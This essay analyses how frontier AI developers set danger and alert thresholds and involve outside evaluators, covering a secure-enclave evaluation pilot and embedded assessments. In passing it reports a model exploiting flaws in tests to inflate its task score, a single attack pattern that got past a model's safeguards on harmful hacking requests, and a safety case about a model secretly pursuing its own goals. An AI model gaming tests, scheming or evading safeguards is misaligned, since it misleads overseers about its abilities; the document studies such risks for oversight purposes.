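By February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but described such assessments as more subjective than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgment alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic thus acted as if the threshold may have been reached, which is sensible when a test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. But a report takes much less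 work than new safeguards, and it doesn't by itself make the model safer.

Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy required the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since a February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has presented its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

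Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the formula. For each danger threshold (a "Critical Capability Level"), Google sets a lower "alert threshold" and calls the distance between them a safety buffer. It does not specify the buffer's size in points. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the danger threshold, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response.

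Google's buffer also has to cover progress between tests. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular test are below the danger threshold too, according to a passage in the Gemini 2.5 Pro documentation cited in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). The formula would need another term for this. If new models might gain 6 points on the official test before the developer tests again, the alert level in the first example should be 26 instead of 32.

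Google may also raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it finds that the model is still far from danger. This can be legitimate, because a false alarm provides new information about b and s. Suppose the developer with five earlier models tests a sixth, which scores 40 on the proxy and 38 on the official test. Adding the new difference of −2 lowers b to 3.8 and s to 7.7, which raises the alert level from 26.3 to 29.4, so the next model to score 40 should still trigger an alarm. A company that instead moved the threshold above 40 would lose most of its protection. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework, criticizes it for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability, and Google's rule for moving thresholds does not address that criticism.

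Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical threshold, it must also reduce them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. If a proxy fails to flag a model that has reached Critical, OpenAI is left with a dangerous model inside the company without the required safeguards, so it needs a proxy that works before training is finished. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to adopt them.

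In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described this framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation is meant to provide a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, introduces such safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before release. A safety case would be a good place to state the proxy's past errors and the margin the company has allowed for them.

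### Google's double-blind pilot

A developer could avoid forecasting by having someone else run the official test before release, but secrecy is an obstacle. Google's pilot, announced in August 2026, tried to remove it by using a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company hosting it shouldn't be able to read the contents. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure.

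1. The developer prepares its model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and checks that this is the software they agreed on.
4. If the two programs have to work closely together, each party can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practice with.
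5. Both upload their real code and data. They may black out secret parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, the enclave confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to one or both of them.

Two organizations acted as evaluators. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed, and its staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote PySyft, explains who could see what.

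| | Google | The evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Prompts | No | Yes |
| Model's answers | No | Yes |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | Only in part |

The last row describes the main weakness. Gemini depends on proprietary code that Google couldn't easily replace with open-source equivalents, so nobody could inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The evaluators had to trust that the hidden code didn't copy their prompts.

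They had to trust Google in other ways too. An enclave normally protects its users from the cloud company, assuming that the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer being tested, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google. The arrangement is still much safer for the prompts than sending them to Google's ordinary servers, but "cryptographic guarantee" overstates the protection.

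The pilot also doesn't show whether the method would work for the tests that matter most for danger thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model that ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models would need encrypted clusters of many machines. Unlike AILuminate, a hacking test may need tools, a simulated network and days of computing, which would be harder to run in an enclave that restricts outside communication. The technical report gives no scores, so readers can't tell from it whether secrecy changes the results.

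Still, the pilot went far beyond its 2024 predecessor, in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried the software on GPT-2, an old public model, with five rows of a public dataset. If the method becomes routine, owners of secret tests could run them more often without using up their questions. Developers would then have more pairs of proxy and official scores and could set their alert levels using data from ten or twenty models instead of four or five.

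### How much access outside evaluators get

Secrecy protects the test questions, but it doesn't ensure that evaluators see a model's best performance. Evaluators often have only days to test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most evaluators can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning, but can't examine the model's internal workings or train it further.

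The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access. That may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, but the code doesn't specify what any of these require. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the code | Might suit |
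|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | State of the art | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | All internals, plus the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

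The match to the code is the researchers' own interpretation and has no legal force. Their last condition is demanding because the release of any model near a danger threshold should depend on the test result, so companies would have to give outsiders the most access to the models they most want to protect. Charnock and colleagues concede that deeper access could leak trade secrets or help someone misuse a model, but they think companies can manage these risks with restricted interfaces, temporary accounts and other measures that auditors in other industries already accept.

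### When the outside score is too low

Outside evaluators' lack of time and access is an objection to relying on them at all. A developer's staff know their model well and can test it for months, so an outside evaluator may miss abilities that the staff would have found. Replacing the proxy with an official score could therefore make a dangerous model look safer.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the higher budget. OpenAI recommends reporting such a score as a lower bound. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, because a low success rate can still be dangerous. If an attempt costs $50 and one in ten works, an attacker who can tell which one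 worked pays about $500 per success on average, and a danger threshold set at a 50 percent success rate would be far too high.

Developers can help outside evaluators. OpenAI, for example, advises them on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent. This should reduce the outsider's disadvantage, but an evaluator that follows the developer's advice may also miss what the developer missed, and then both their scores will be too low.

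Another response is to bring outside evaluators into the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, and Transluce and Goodfire, which both study the inner workings of models. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

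Embedding deals well with evaluators' lack of time and access. Its effect on their independence is less clear, since the companies choose the evaluators, agree the scope with them and can presumably end the arrangement. A delay could also matter a great deal if the finding concerns a model about to be released. These arrangements are only weeks old, so there is little evidence yet on whether embedded evaluators find dangerous abilities that a company's own tests miss.

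Outsiders can also be useful without being better than the developer at everything. In its test of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got past the model's safeguards on every harmful hacking request OpenAI had supplied. If weak elicitation makes both scores too low, the higher one is closer to the truth, but this rule fails when the higher score is inflated. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests.

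Reviewers can find serious problems without running a test. Barrett and five colleagues spent about one day a week for three months examining Google's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They had little help from Google. Google assumed that a model would need to be as good at stealth as the most skilled people, and used proxy tasks to show that Gemini wasn't. The reviewers pointed to two incidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. If a model could do similar damage without stealth, the proxy measures the wrong ability, and adding a margin to the score wouldn't fix that.

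Even when the test measures the right ability, the developer should allow for weak elicitation in the official score. If a determined attacker could get 10 points more out of a model than the official evaluator does, a danger threshold of 50 should drop to 40, which lowers the alert level in the first example from 32 to 22. Google accepts that its tests must be conservative for this reason, except in AI research. It doesn't expect anyone else to try significantly harder there than its own staff, so it also looks at how much its models are already speeding up its own work.
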